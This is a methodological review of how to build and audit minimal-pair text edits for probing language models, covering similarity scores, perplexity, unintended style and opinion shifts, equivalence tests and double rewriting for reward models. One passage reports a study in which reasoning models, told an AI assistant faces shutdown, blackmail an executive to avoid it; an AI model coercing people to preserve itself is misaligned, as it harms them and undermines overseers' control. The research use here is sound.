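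The similarity measure can also miss changes in style. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve or rewrite 300 personal stories. The average similarity between originals and rewrites was between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. Van Nuenen takes this as confirmation that the content survived. With the prompt to improve the story, however, the number of commas rose by 67%, contractions became 31% rarer, and the share of stories with at least one dash went from 26% to 72%. All three models moved all 13 of the study's style measures in the same direction. In a minimal pair, each of these shifts would be an off-target change, yet the average rewrite would pass a similarity threshold of 0.8.

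*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models changed the meaning of essays considerably even when asked to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. When asked for a general revision, the models moved the essays in a common direction in embedding space, while people's revisions moved them less and in more varied directions. Similarity scores measure the size of a movement but not its direction. This is a serious limitation for anyone building a dataset, because scattered changes tend to average out over many pairs, while changes in a common direction accumulate into a confound.

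### Should edits be minimal at all?

Howard and colleagues object that minimal edits are monotonous and often unnatural. In one of their examples, a reviewer "had to rent a Dreamcast" to play a game and can't wait to buy the game for another console. An automatic editor changed "Unfortunately" at the start of the review to "Fortunately", which left the review positive but made it make less sense.

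NeuroCounterfactuals extracts the words for concrete things from a sentence, such as "dreamcast" and "ps2". A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned only on text with the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence that must contain those words. The looser variant keeps only the first word of the original, while the tighter one keeps the longest neutral opening. The tighter variant ended the game review with "i can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox", which changed the verdict but also added a third console, the Xbox.

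The researchers trained sentiment classifiers on 8,173 original sentences plus 2,203 edits from each source. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

| Source of edits | Edit distance | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Amazon reviews | Hand-edited film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 90.4% | 92.1% |
| People | 20 | 91.0% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, tighter | 48 | 92.0% | 91.9% | 94.8% |
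| NeuroCounterfactuals, looser | 89 | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.4% |

The larger edits beat the human ones by about a point on short film reviews (SST-2), matched them on Amazon reviews and did worse on hand-edited reviews. The gain on SST-2 is open to doubt because the researchers had fine-tuned their GPT-2 models on that dataset, including its test sentences, and the edits may have carried over some of its style. The researchers think it unlikely that the classifier saw SST-2 text directly.

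More freedom did not help in general either. When Howard and colleagues compared their edits that were most and least similar to the original text, the more similar ones gave slightly better results on most test sets. They conclude that the best edits fall somewhere between minimal changes and free rewriting. They also read 50 of the tighter edits and found that only about half had changed the sentiment. A classifier can evidently still learn from training data with many such failures, but about half of these edits would have the wrong label if used as minimal pairs.

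The argument for small edits is that they make it easier to tell which change affected the model. If a model reacts differently to two texts that differ in one word, that word is responsible. If they differ in ten words, any of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations could be. On this basis, Ross and colleagues suggest calling an edit minimal if no smaller part of it would have been enough to change the prediction. MiCE doesn't guarantee this, but anyone can approximate it by undoing each change in turn and rerunning the judge, which takes ten checks for ten changes. If undoing a change leaves the new label in place, the change was probably unnecessary, unless the text needs it to stay coherent, as with a pronoun or a star rating.

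Even a one-word edit can't show which property of the word the model reacted to. Replacing "praised" with "sued", for example, changes both attitude and topic. Varying the edits helps separate the two. If one pair uses "sued", another "criticized" and a third "ignored", all three words express a hostile attitude, but only "sued" involves the law. The edits can stay small as long as they vary in kind, so the two sides of the debate are less opposed than they look. Standard diversity scores don't encourage this kind of variety, because they usually count the words in which two edits of the same text differ. In *CEval*, that count had a correlation of 0.93 with distance from the original, so an editor can raise its diversity score by changing more of the text.

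### No editor won on every measure

Nguyen and colleagues compared four automatic editors (MiCE, CREST, GBDA and LLAMA-2) with people on 488 film reviews. GBDA, a method for attacking classifiers, uses gradients to find replacement words and penalizes unnatural text. LLAMA-2, a general language model from Meta, received a simple prompt with one example. GPT-3.5 rated the grammar, cohesion and fluency of each edit from 1 to 5, and the last column gives the average.

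| Editor | Flip rate | Tokens changed | Perplexity (GPT-2) | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 62.1 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | 97% | 46.1 | 84.1 | 2.30 |
| CREST | 71% | 70.5 | 44.7 | 2.27 |
| LLAMA-2 | 70% | 73.9 | 41.3 | 3.14 |
| Experts | 81% | 29.3 | 56.2 | 2.96 |
| Crowd workers | 85% | 25.0 | 52.4 | 2.93 |

MiCE and GBDA flipped the most labels, but they had access to the classifier that scored them. GPT-3.5 rated LLAMA-2's text highest, and LLAMA-2 changed about three times as many tokens as the crowd workers. Results were similar on the inference examples, where GBDA flipped 94% of the labels with a quality score of 2.16, while LLAMA-2 flipped 39% with a score of 3.63. CREST made the smallest edits there, averaging 3.5 tokens, but the benchmark counts distance only for successful edits, and CREST succeeded on only 39% of the texts. An editor's average edit can therefore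 look small just because the editor failed on the hard texts.

This result is from 2024, and stronger models have since overcome the low flip rates on film reviews. The result still shows that two measures of fluency can disagree, since CREST's edits had a lower perplexity than the human ones but the worst GPT-3.5 quality score of all. GPT-3.5's scores also need caution because it rated LLAMA-2's text above the experts' text, as did a second model judge, Mistral 7B. Without human raters, the comparison can't show whether LLAMA-2 wrote better or whether language models overrate text written by other language models.

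### Why low perplexity is the wrong goal

In a minimal pair, the edit should be about as predictable as the original, although researchers usually treat lower perplexity as better. Automatic editors tend to make the text too predictable. On the reviews that both MiCE and experts had edited, the masked-loss ratio was 0.949 for MiCE and 1.01 for the experts. The decoded biographies were also more predictable than the real ones. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), human text had a perplexity of 23.7 under GPT-2, while text from a version of Mistral 7B trained to imitate human style had a perplexity of 9.0.

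A fluency filter can make predictability a worse confound. Suppose a researcher keeps only the edits that have lower perplexity than their originals, and all the edits go from negative to positive. The positive text in every remaining pair is then also the more predictable one, so predictability is perfectly confounded with the target property.

Selecting for low perplexity may also favor larger edits. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, tested five editors on short film reviews. For editors that swap individual words, more swaps generally meant higher perplexity. For editors that let a language model write the new sentence, larger changes went with lower perplexity. Polyjuice's edits were the least similar to the originals and had a median perplexity of 139, while two prompts for GPT-4 Turbo gave more similar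 edits with perplexities of 277 and 312. McAleese and Keane's explanation is that a language model can rewrite the original into something more predictable. This is plausible, but three data points are weak evidence for a trend.

A two-sided check works better. It uses the logarithm of the ratio of the edit's perplexity to the original's, which is about 0.4 for the surgeon's lawsuit and would be −0.4 if the edit went the other way. Pairs with large positive or negative values are suspicious, and the average should be close to zero for negative-to-positive edits and for positive-to-negative edits.

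A rewrite can pass this check and still change the style. In van Nuenen's study, GPT-5.4 changed the 13 style measures least, by 0.60 standard deviations on average, but lowered perplexity most, by 1.18. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the style measures by 1.45 and perplexity by only 0.19. Ranking the two models by perplexity alone would put Gemini first, even though it changed the style more.

### Predictable to which model?

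Most of these perplexities come from GPT-2, but a probe reads the activations of some other model, which may assign different perplexities to the same texts. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) measures perplexity with the same model that wrote the text. The model's own writing often had the lowest perplexity, human writing generally had higher perplexity, and human text that the model had revised fell in between. An edit can therefore have low perplexity under the model that wrote it but high perplexity under the model being probed.

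Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, provide evidence that this matters for measured effects. They placed reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before acting, in a scenario where an AI assistant is about to be shut down and can blackmail the executive in charge. They inserted sentences into the written reasoning that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For comparison, they had the model continue its own reasoning from the same point many times and selected continuations with the intended meaning.

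The first three kinds of sentence barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The reasoning immediately after the insertion showed no reaction to about a quarter of the foreign sentences, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. Sentences from the same model's other runs did no better than handwritten ones, so an inserted sentence has to be one that the model could plausibly have written in that place, not just one that it wrote at some point.

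The gap may be partly due to differences in what the sentences said. Macar and colleagues used embedding similarity to select resampled sentences with the intended meaning, but two sentences can both express doubt, one much more strongly than the other. Still, a researcher who edits a model's reasoning by hand and sees no effect shouldn't conclude that the edited property is unimportant.

If the model under study generated the texts, the researcher can resample from the point of the edit and keep a continuation that has the new value of the target property. For a film review written by a person, neither version comes from that model, but the two should at least have about the same perplexity under it. Perplexity under that model is therefore more relevant than perplexity under GPT-2.

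## How can unintended changes in length, sentiment or topic be found?

A short edit that reads well can still make a text more cheerful, more partisan or harder to read. To find such changes, a researcher has to decide which features should stay the same and measure them in each original text and its edited version.

### What editors change unasked

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, gave the same editing task to people and to Llama 3.3 70B. Each text was a short account of a personal experience, either true or invented, and came with a deception classifier's verdict. The editors had up to ten attempts to reverse the verdict while preserving the meaning, writing naturally and staying within 20 words of the original length. The researchers then measured 30 linguistic features in 223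 human and 278 model rewrites and subtracted the values for the originals.

| Feature | Average change, people | Average change, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Tone (0 negative, 100 positive) | −1.0 | +15.3 |
| Analytical style (0 to 100) | −0.3 | +26.9 |
| Words | −3.5 | +1.5 |
| Syllables | −1.3 | +34.0 |
| Sentences | −2.4 | −4.3 |
| School grade needed to read the text | +3.2 | +7.9 |

A word count would have missed most of these changes. Llama's rewrites were less than two words longer than the originals but had 34 more syllables, because Llama used longer words. It also used fewer sentences. Llama made the tone brighter by adding praise. The share of positive words rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share of negative words hardly changed. One account of a breakfast with a niece ended with blue sky and a slight breeze, while Llama's version ended by calling it "a perfect day to spend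 quality time with my niece". Some of the added praise was deliberate, since Llama's description of its strategy mentions words like "lovely" that would make the account sound sincere.

Asking a model to add one quality to a text can also add another. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) had two models edit their own answers to ethical questions. GPT-4 then compared each edit with a neutral one and chose which better fitted a second word, so a rate near 50% would mean no systematic effect. When Llama 3 8B made its answers more "humorous", GPT-4 judged them more "demeaning" 100% of the time. When Mistral 7B made its answers "witty", GPT-4 judged them more "harassing" 78% of the time, and when it made them support the "value of freedom", more "manipulative" 85% of the time. These rates measure how often the edited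 answers fitted the word better, not by how much, so even the "humorous" answers may have been only slightly demeaning.

Editing can also shift the opinion a text expresses. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve social media posts on topics such as abortion, atheism and feminism while preserving the author's voice and meaning. In an invented example from the paper, "AI might be a useful tool" for education becomes "Let's embrace the potential of AI". Five classifiers per topic scored every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Gemma 3 12B moved the posts toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism, and the other models showed broadly similar shifts. The main analysis excludes posts that switched sides, so it measures only changes in the strength of an opinion, but including those posts gave similar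 results.

Each classifier scores a post by comparing its embedding with the average embeddings of human posts for and against the issue, and polished prose may resemble one side more for reasons unrelated to opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked the scores by adding ideological viewpoints to the prompt. The shift in favor of abortion weakened as the viewpoint became more conservative, and eventually reversed. This shows that the scores respond to opinion, but polish could still add a constant amount to them.

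A model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how its edits shift a text, so it is better to measure the edits directly. Stated opinions correlated at only 0.41 with the shifts the models introduced. On atheism, the models expressed a favorable opinion but shifted other people's posts against it.

### Measuring a feature within pairs

Suppose that a researcher has 500 pairs and that the edits are 6 words longer than the originals on average. The standard deviation (SD) of the 500 differences is 15 words. Dividing the mean by the SD gives a paired effect size of 0.4. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the edit is the longer text in

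Φ(6/15) = Φ(0.4) ≈ 66%

of pairs, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. Somebody who always chose the longer text would therefore pick out the edit two times in three.

Comparing all edits with all originals would hide this. Suppose the reviews vary widely in length, with an SD of 60. The usual measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen edit is longer than a randomly chosen original. It equals 0.5 if neither tends to be longer and 1 if every edit is longer than every original. Here it is Φ(6/(60√2)), or about 0.53.

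| | Within pairs | All edits against all originals |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant SD | 15 (differences) | 60 (lengths) |
| Effect size | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the edit is longer | 66% | 53% |
| *t* statistic | 8.9 | 1.6 |

The unpaired test would not be significant (*p* = 0.11). The two texts in a pair share a topic and an author, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the variation that hides the difference in the unpaired test. A probe trained on pairs benefits from the same subtraction, so the audit should also compare texts within pairs.

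With 30 features, about one or two will look significant at the 5% level by chance, so the *p*-values need a correction for multiple tests. Even a shift of half a word becomes statistically significant with 5,000 pairs. In both cases, the effect size is more useful than the *p*-value.

The average change should also be split by the direction of the edit. Let *d*₁ be the average change in a feature when an edit makes a text positive, and *d*₂ the average change when an edit makes a text negative. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of pair, its positive texts exceed its negative texts on that feature by

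(*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

In a dataset balanced between the two directions of editing, any change the editor makes equally in both cancels out. In the deception study, Llama raised the reading level by 7.1 grades when it made lies look true and by 9.0 grades when it made truths look false. If the dataset paired only lies with their edited versions, the "true" texts would be 7.1 grades harder to read than the "false" ones. In a balanced dataset, they would be 0.9 grades easier. Human rewrites changed the reading level by 4.0 and 2.0 grades, which leaves a difference of 1.0 in a balanced dataset. So although Llama changed the reading level far more than people did, both sets of edits would confound reading level with truthfulness to about the same degree. A double rewrite also targets the change shared by both directions, and can do so even if all the originals have the same label.

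An average can stay the same while the spread changes. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that rewriting by language models reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%, which corresponds to a fall in SD of 11% to 29%. An editor could make simple texts more complex and complex texts simpler without changing the mean. *Stance Drift* (2026) instead reports that neutral messages became opinionated after passing through a model. If some of these messages shifted in favor of a proposal and others against it, their average stance would still look neutral. Comparing the SDs of originals and edits can reveal such changes, as can counting how many texts move between categories such as "against", "neutral" and "in favor".

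### When the type of edit changes the length

Some types of edit change a sentence's length no matter who or what makes them. Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages for *BLiMPPI*, which tests models on words such as "anymore" and "ever" that usually need a negation or a similar context. Their program makes a sentence ungrammatical by either dropping the negative word or swapping it for a positive one. Dropping turns "She does not drink milk anymore" into "She drinks milk anymore", which is two words shorter. Swapping "few of them" for "some of them" keeps the length the same.

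Length matters because each additional word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1. A test that compares total probabilities therefore favors the shorter sentence, which here is the ungrammatical one. Güven and colleagues used perplexity, which averages over the words and removes much of this advantage. But averaging can overcorrect when the dropped words were easy to predict, because the remaining words are then harder to predict on average.

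Güven and colleagues compare how models perform on pairs made by dropping a word and pairs made by swapping one. A gap would suggest that length affects the results, but it wouldn't prove this. The program swaps only words that it can't remove, such as "nobody", so the two groups of sentences also differ in other ways. Applying both methods to the same sentence gives a cleaner comparison. For example, replacing "never" with "often" or removing it makes "She never drinks milk anymore" ungrammatical, but only removing it changes the length.

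Editing a sentence to make it false can also change its length. "Paris is not in France" is one word longer than "Paris is in France", while "Paris is in Spain" is the same length. If every false sentence in a dataset contains an added "not", both length and negation are confounds. Swapping the place name avoids both, but the researcher must still check that the false names aren't rarer than the true ones.

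### Showing that a feature stayed the same

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two sets of texts are the same. If the researcher in the earlier example had only 20 pairs, with the same average difference of 6 words and SD of 15, the paired test would give *p* = 0.09. The edited texts would still be 6 words longer on average, but the test would not detect the difference.

An *equivalence test* requires evidence that any average shift is too small to matter. The researcher first sets the largest shift that would be harmless, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose the limit for length is 1.5 words in either direction. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the average difference and checks that it lies entirely between −1.5 and +1.5. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit. With 500 pairs and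 an SD of 15 words, the interval extends 1.1 words to either side of the average difference, so the edits pass only if their average length is within 0.4 words of the originals' average.

Researchers need a reason for the limit they choose. Here, 1.5 words is a tenth of the SD, and a shift of that size would make the edit longer than the original in 54% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. With a limit this strict, a researcher needs about 860 pairs for an 80% chance of passing, even if the true shift is zero.

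The deception study shows why the distinction matters. To check that the rewrites had kept the meaning, Pfründer and colleagues had other people rate, from 1 to 5, how realistically each account followed from a summary of the original. The originals averaged 3.56 and Llama's rewrites 3.66, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.11). But this *p*-value is corrected for three comparisons, and without the correction it is about 0.04. The Bayes factor of 0.70 means that the ratings were only 1.4 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, which is hardly any evidence that the two were the same. An equivalence test gives a clearer answer. From the published figures, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.18 points, so the rewrites pass if the limit is 0.2 and fail if it is 0.1. Either way, the ratings didn't reveal that the tone had risen by 15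 points, because they concern only the events in the accounts.

### Running classifiers on both texts

Counting words and syllables is easy, but measuring topic, formality and emotion requires a classifier. The researcher runs it on the original text and the edited version, then compares the scores within each pair, as with length. For yes-or-no attributes, it helps to count gains and losses separately. If 40 of 500 edits gain a complaint about the price and 38 lose one, 16% of the pairs have changed, but such complaints have hardly become more common. Changes in both directions add noise, whereas 78 gains and no losses would be a confound.

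Some of the apparent changes will be due to the classifier's inconsistency. *SlopShape* (2026) scored AI-written blog posts on a list of features before and after a model reworded them. In a check of 20 posts, 16.0% of the answers changed after rewording, but 10.9% changed when the same text was scored twice, so inconsistency could account for about two-thirds of the apparent effect. Any audit that uses a language model as a judge should also score the same text twice.

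A classifier may also respond to the target property itself. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) removed references to Islam from harmless internet comments and scored both versions with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. For edits that a language model had written and human raters had approved as equally harmless, the toxicity score still fell by an average of 0.15. The classifier had apparently associated mentions of Islam with toxicity, the kind of bias the study set out to find. A researcher who relied on the score alone would have wrongly reported an unintended change in toxicity. If a classifier finds a shift, people should therefore label some of the pairs before anyone discards them.

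The method by Jones and colleagues helps choose which attributes to test. For each word in an editing instruction, such as "witty", it computes how the model's internal representation of a neutral prompt would have to change to make the "witty" output more likely. If the changes for "witty" and "harassing" point in nearly the same direction, the two instructions probably have similar effects. People then mark the similarities they wouldn't expect, and the researchers test those on actual edits. For Llama 3 8B, the side effects selected this way occurred in 86% of comparisons on average, compared with 43% for side effects selected only because people wouldn't expect them. The method needs access to the model's gradients, so it works for open models but not for an editor available only through an interface.

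### Guessing which text is the edit

Several shifts that look harmless individually can, when combined, distinguish the edited text from the original. If ten features each had a paired effect size of 0.2, any one of them would identify the edited text in 58% of pairs. If the features varied independently, all ten together would identify it in 74% of pairs, which is Φ(0.2 × √10).

To find such combinations, a researcher can train a classifier on the off-target features alone. The researcher puts the two texts of each pair in random order and subtracts the features of one from those of the other. A logistic regression then uses these differences to predict which text is the edit. Both texts of a pair must be in the same set, training or test, because otherwise the classifier may recognize a text's partner. If each of 500 pairs is tested once, an accuracy between about 46% and 54% is compatible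 with guessing.

Pfründer and colleagues ran a version of this test on single texts, using their 30 features. For human rewrites, the AUC was 0.73 with logistic regression and 0.83 with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. For Llama's rewrites, it was 1.00 with both, although readers had rated these rewrites at least as faithful to the summaries as the originals. The test set had only 114 texts, but perfect separation leaves little doubt that Llama's rewrites have a recognizable style.

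A classifier trained to predict which text in a pair is the edit can reveal traces of the editor, while one trained to predict which text has a given value of the target property, such as positive sentiment, can reveal confounds. The two tasks are equivalent only if all the edits go in one direction. In a dataset with equal numbers of edits in each direction, a classifier might identify the edit every time but predict sentiment no better than chance. The classifier's features must not measure the target property itself, so a tone score is valid for pairs that differ in gender but not for pairs that differ in sentiment.

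Accuracy far below 50% is as much of a warning as accuracy far above it. Güven and colleagues tested their pairs with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. Averaged across languages, it picked the grammatical sentence 63% of the time, so simple word sequences were often enough to identify the right answer. But on the 449 Persian pairs, it was right only 34% of the time. Something in the Persian word sequences consistently favored the wrong sentence, perhaps the higher frequency of affirmative verbs. Larger models were also more accurate on the pairs that the 5-gram model got right, averaging 94.5% compared with 87.7% on the rest.

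### Comparing meaning graphs

Feature counts don't capture who did what to whom. "The surgeon praised the nurse" and "The nurse praised the surgeon" have the same words, length and tone. *Abstract Meaning Representation* (AMR) distinguishes them by representing each sentence as a graph. In the first sentence's graph, a node for the praising links to the surgeon as the person who gives it and to the nurse as the person who receives it. In the second sentence's graph, these roles are swapped. The passive "The nurse was praised by the surgeon" has the same graph as the first sentence because the graph represents the event rather than the grammar.

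This makes AMR well suited to checking pairs that should differ only in grammar. Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026), in *SLAM*, watermark text using directions in a model's activations that represent grammatical constructions such as the passive. To find these directions, they had Qwen3.5 9B write pairs of sentences with the same meaning for 14 constructions, then used the program AMRLib to check that the meanings matched. They also spread the pairs over finance, biology, sports, fiction and news, so that no construction would always appear with the same topic.

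If the target property is part of the meaning, the graphs of the original and edited sentences must differ. Changing "The surgeon praised the nurse" to "The surgeon criticized the nurse" replaces one node. Changing it to "The surgeon criticized the nurse in court" also adds a node for the court and a link to it. A program can list these differences and flag every pair with differences beyond the expected one.

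AMR leaves out tense and articles, so a comparison based on it would miss an edit that also moved the story from the present to the past. It would probably also miss the scare quotes that one of Kaushik and colleagues' workers used to turn praise into sarcasm. Parsers make mistakes, particularly on long or informal sentences, so some of the listed differences will be parsing errors.

### What readers should look for

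To rate their edits of internet comments, Fryer and colleagues used four questions:

| Dimension | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency and consistency | Is the edit natural, and does it make sense throughout? | Yes, no, unsure |
| Sensitive attribute | Does it still refer to the group? | Explicitly, implicitly, not at all |
| Label | Should it get the same toxicity label as the original? | Yes, no, unsure |
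| Meaning | How similar are its meaning and format? | 0 to 4 |

On the last question, an edit scores 4 if it only removes the reference, 3 if it substitutes something similar or neutral, such as "Christian" for "Muslim", and 2 if it makes small additions or changes the topic. Lower scores mean that the edit is too different to be useful. The same questions work for other targets with small adjustments. For a sentiment edit, the second question would be whether any of the old sentiment remains, and the third whether a chosen off-target label, such as the film's genre, is still the same.

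The researchers used these questions to compare four ways of removing references to Islam: deleting words on a list, replacing them with Christian equivalents, using Polyjuice, and giving LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". The last two columns count only edits that also passed the first three questions.

| Method | Fluent | No reference left | Same label | Meaning 2 or higher | Meaning 3 or higher |
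|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 47% | 88% | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Swapping words | 97% | 89% | 100% | 85% | 84% |
| Polyjuice | 71% | 15% | 89% | 11% | 5% |
| LaMDA | 96% | 71% | 96% | 62% | 39% |

Raising the standard for meaning from 2 to 3 barely changes the pass rate for swapping, but it reduces LaMDA's from 62% to 39%. More than a third of the LaMDA edits that pass at the lower standard therefore contain additions, deletions or changes of topic that a strict minimal pair should not have. Newer models are probably better at removing every reference, but the stricter standard is still the right one for minimal pairs. Swapping did less well on other groups. Only 42% of its edits to comments about transgender people were free of references, partly because a phrase like "cisgender athletes" still refers to the same subject.

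A fixed list of questions can also fail to cover an obvious change. In one comment, LaMDA changed headscarves to yarmulkes and Muslims to Jews. It also changed "woman" to "man", since yarmulkes are usually worn by men, and added a missing article. A rater could reasonably have approved this edit on all four dimensions. But if many edits replaced women with men, gender would become a confound in a dataset about religion.

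Open-ended questions are better at finding changes that nobody thought to list. Pfründer and colleagues recommend that future studies show readers the original and the rewrite without context and ask them to describe the differences in their own words. For counterfactual edits, the readers shouldn't know the target property or which text came first. The researcher then groups their answers and counts how many pairs show each kind of change. If a change occurs in 5% of pairs, a random sample of 50 pairs has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of including it at least once. The researcher can then define a measure for a recurring change and test it on pairs that the readers haven't seen.

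It also helps to read the pairs on which models behave most unusually. For most languages in this part of their audit, Güven and colleagues showed speakers ten pairs that models had answered correctly by the widest margin, ten they had answered wrongly by the widest margin, and ten random ones. In 9.6% of judgments, speakers flagged the pair as lacking the intended contrast, and in English the rate was 30%. Two-thirds of such a sample are extreme cases, so a researcher should use only the random pairs to estimate the rate for the full dataset.

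### Why no checklist is complete

All these tests depend on someone having measured or noticed the right feature. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, work out how much an unmeasured feature can distort an estimated effect. They consider a researcher estimating how one property of a text, such as humor, affects an outcome, such as a reader's reaction. Humorous film scripts also tend to be more optimistic, so the researcher has to adjust for the rest of the text. But any description of the rest, whether a list of features or an embedding, leaves something out. The error this can cause is called *omitted-variable bias*.

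The size of the possible error depends on two quantities that the researcher can estimate. *Fidelity*, σ², is the average squared error when a model predicts the outcome from the target property and the measured features. *Overlap*, ν², describes how easily the measured features reveal the value of the target. If *p* is the probability, given those features, that a text has the target property, the contribution of such texts to ν² is

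1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*).

This is 4 if the features give no clue (*p* = 0.5), 11 if *p* is 0.9 and 101 if *p* is 0.99. Despite the names, lower values are better for both quantities. Lin and colleagues show that the error in the estimated effect is at most

σ × ν × *C*_Y × *C*_D,

where *C*_Y stands for how much the omitted features would help to predict the outcome, and *C*_D for how much they would change the adjustment for the target. Dividing the estimated effect by σν gives the *robustness value*. The sign of the effect is safe as long as *C*_Y × *C*_D stays below it.

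A longer list of features isn't always an improvement. Suppose that the estimated effect is 0.30 with either of two descriptions of the text:

| | Short list of features | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the likelier target value | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| ν | 2.04 | 4.59 |
| Robustness value | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Possible effects if *C*_Y × *C*_D = 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.07 to 0.67 |

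The embedding predicts the outcome better, but it also makes the target easier to predict, and the second effect outweighs the first. With the embedding, the researcher can no longer be sure that the effect is positive. An embedding of the whole text also contains the target property itself, so it could reveal the target even in a perfect minimal pair.

The probability *p* in this calculation comes from the classifier that predicts the target from off-target features. In ideal minimal pairs, the classifier does no better than chance, and ν² has its lowest value of 4. If the off-target features predict the target as reliably as they identified Llama's rewrites, ν² becomes very large, and the researcher needs better pairs because no statistical adjustment can separate the target's effect from the effects of those features.

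*C*_Y and *C*_D describe features that nobody has measured, so the researcher has to choose plausible values for them. A rough guide is to leave out a listed feature, such as length, and see how far the estimate moves. If omitting length alone would reverse the result, an unlisted feature of similar importance could do so too.

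## Can rewriting a text twice cancel the unintended changes?

An audit can reveal that an editor corrects typos or adds praise, but it doesn't remove the effect of those changes from a measurement. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show that rewriting a text twice can correct for these changes without a list of off-target features. The editor changes the target property and then changes it back, and the researcher compares the two rewrites with each other instead of comparing the first with the original.

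The method was developed to study *reward models*, which score the quality of a response to a prompt. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then use its scores to train chatbots. If people often chose the longer of two answers because it was more helpful, the reward model may have learned to favor length itself, and a chatbot trained on its scores may pad its answers. To detect this, a researcher has to know how much the score changes when only the length changes.

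### Three estimates of one effect

Let *w* be 1 for responses that have the target property and 0 for the others, and let *R*(*y*) be the score of response *y*. The naive estimate needs no editing:

naive = (average *R*(*y*) where *w* = 1) − (average *R*(*y*) where *w* = 0).

Every confound distorts this estimate. If the helpful answers in a dataset are also longer, a reward model that responds only to length will appear to reward helpfulness.

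The single-rewrite estimate compares each text with its edit *y*′, which has the opposite value of the target property:

single = *R*(*y*) − *R*(*y*′) if *w* = 1, and *R*(*y*′) − *R*(*y*) if *w* = 0.

The double-rewrite estimate replaces the original with *y*″, the result of editing *y*′ back to the original value:

double = *R*(*y*″) − *R*(*y*′) if *w* = 1, and *R*(*y*′) − *R*(*y*″) if *w* = 0.

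Both formulas subtract the score of the text without the property from the score of the text with it.

The algorithm then averages the double-rewrite estimates in two groups. The mean over the *n*₁ texts that originally had the property is the *effect on the treated*, τ₁. The mean over the *n*₀ texts that didn't have it is the *effect on the untreated*, τ₀. The average effect weights the two by the number of texts:

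τ = (*n*₁τ₁ + *n*₀τ₀) / (*n*₁ + *n*₀).

The first two effects can differ, because making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower the score more than making an unhelpful answer helpful raises it. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o as the editor, and rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### How the effect of corrected typos cancels

In one experiment, the target property was trivial: whether a film review begins with a vowel. The researchers arranged the data so that reviews beginning with a vowel were more likely to contain typos. The editor had to change only the opening, but it also corrected spelling that nobody had asked it to correct. One review received these scores:

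| Text | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if an opening vowel lowered the score by two points. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The typos in the original text caused the two-point difference, and neither rewrite contains them.

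Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimates are correct on average, and approach the true effects as the dataset grows, under two main assumptions. The first is that off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Spelling, formatting and the like follow the same distribution after every rewrite, whether the editor has added the target property or removed it. The second is that these features add a fixed amount to the score, whatever the rest of the text is like. The score then has the form

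*R* = *A*(*w*, *z*) + *B*(*v*),

where *z* stands for features that rewriting leaves alone, such as topic and language, and *v* for features that it may change.

The proof follows from subtraction. Take a text with *w* = 1, and let *v*′ and *v*″ be the changeable features after the first and second rewrites. The double-rewrite estimate is

*A*(1, *z*) − *A*(0, *z*) + *B*(*v*″) − *B*(*v*′).

Because *v*′ and *v*″ come from the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average and leave *A*(1, *z*) − *A*(0, *z*). This is the true effect, since changing only *w* in the original would leave *B*(*v*) unchanged. The single-rewrite estimate ends with *B*(*v*) − *B*(*v*′), which doesn't cancel if the original has typos and the rewrite doesn't. The same argument works for texts with *w* = 0, and the average effect combines the two groups.

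If half the originals have the target property and typos are equally common in both halves, the errors in the single-rewrite estimates cancel in the average effect. The same is true of any change that an editor makes equally in both directions. The second rewrite helps when how common typos are depends on the target property, as in the vowel experiment, or when all the originals have the same value of that property.

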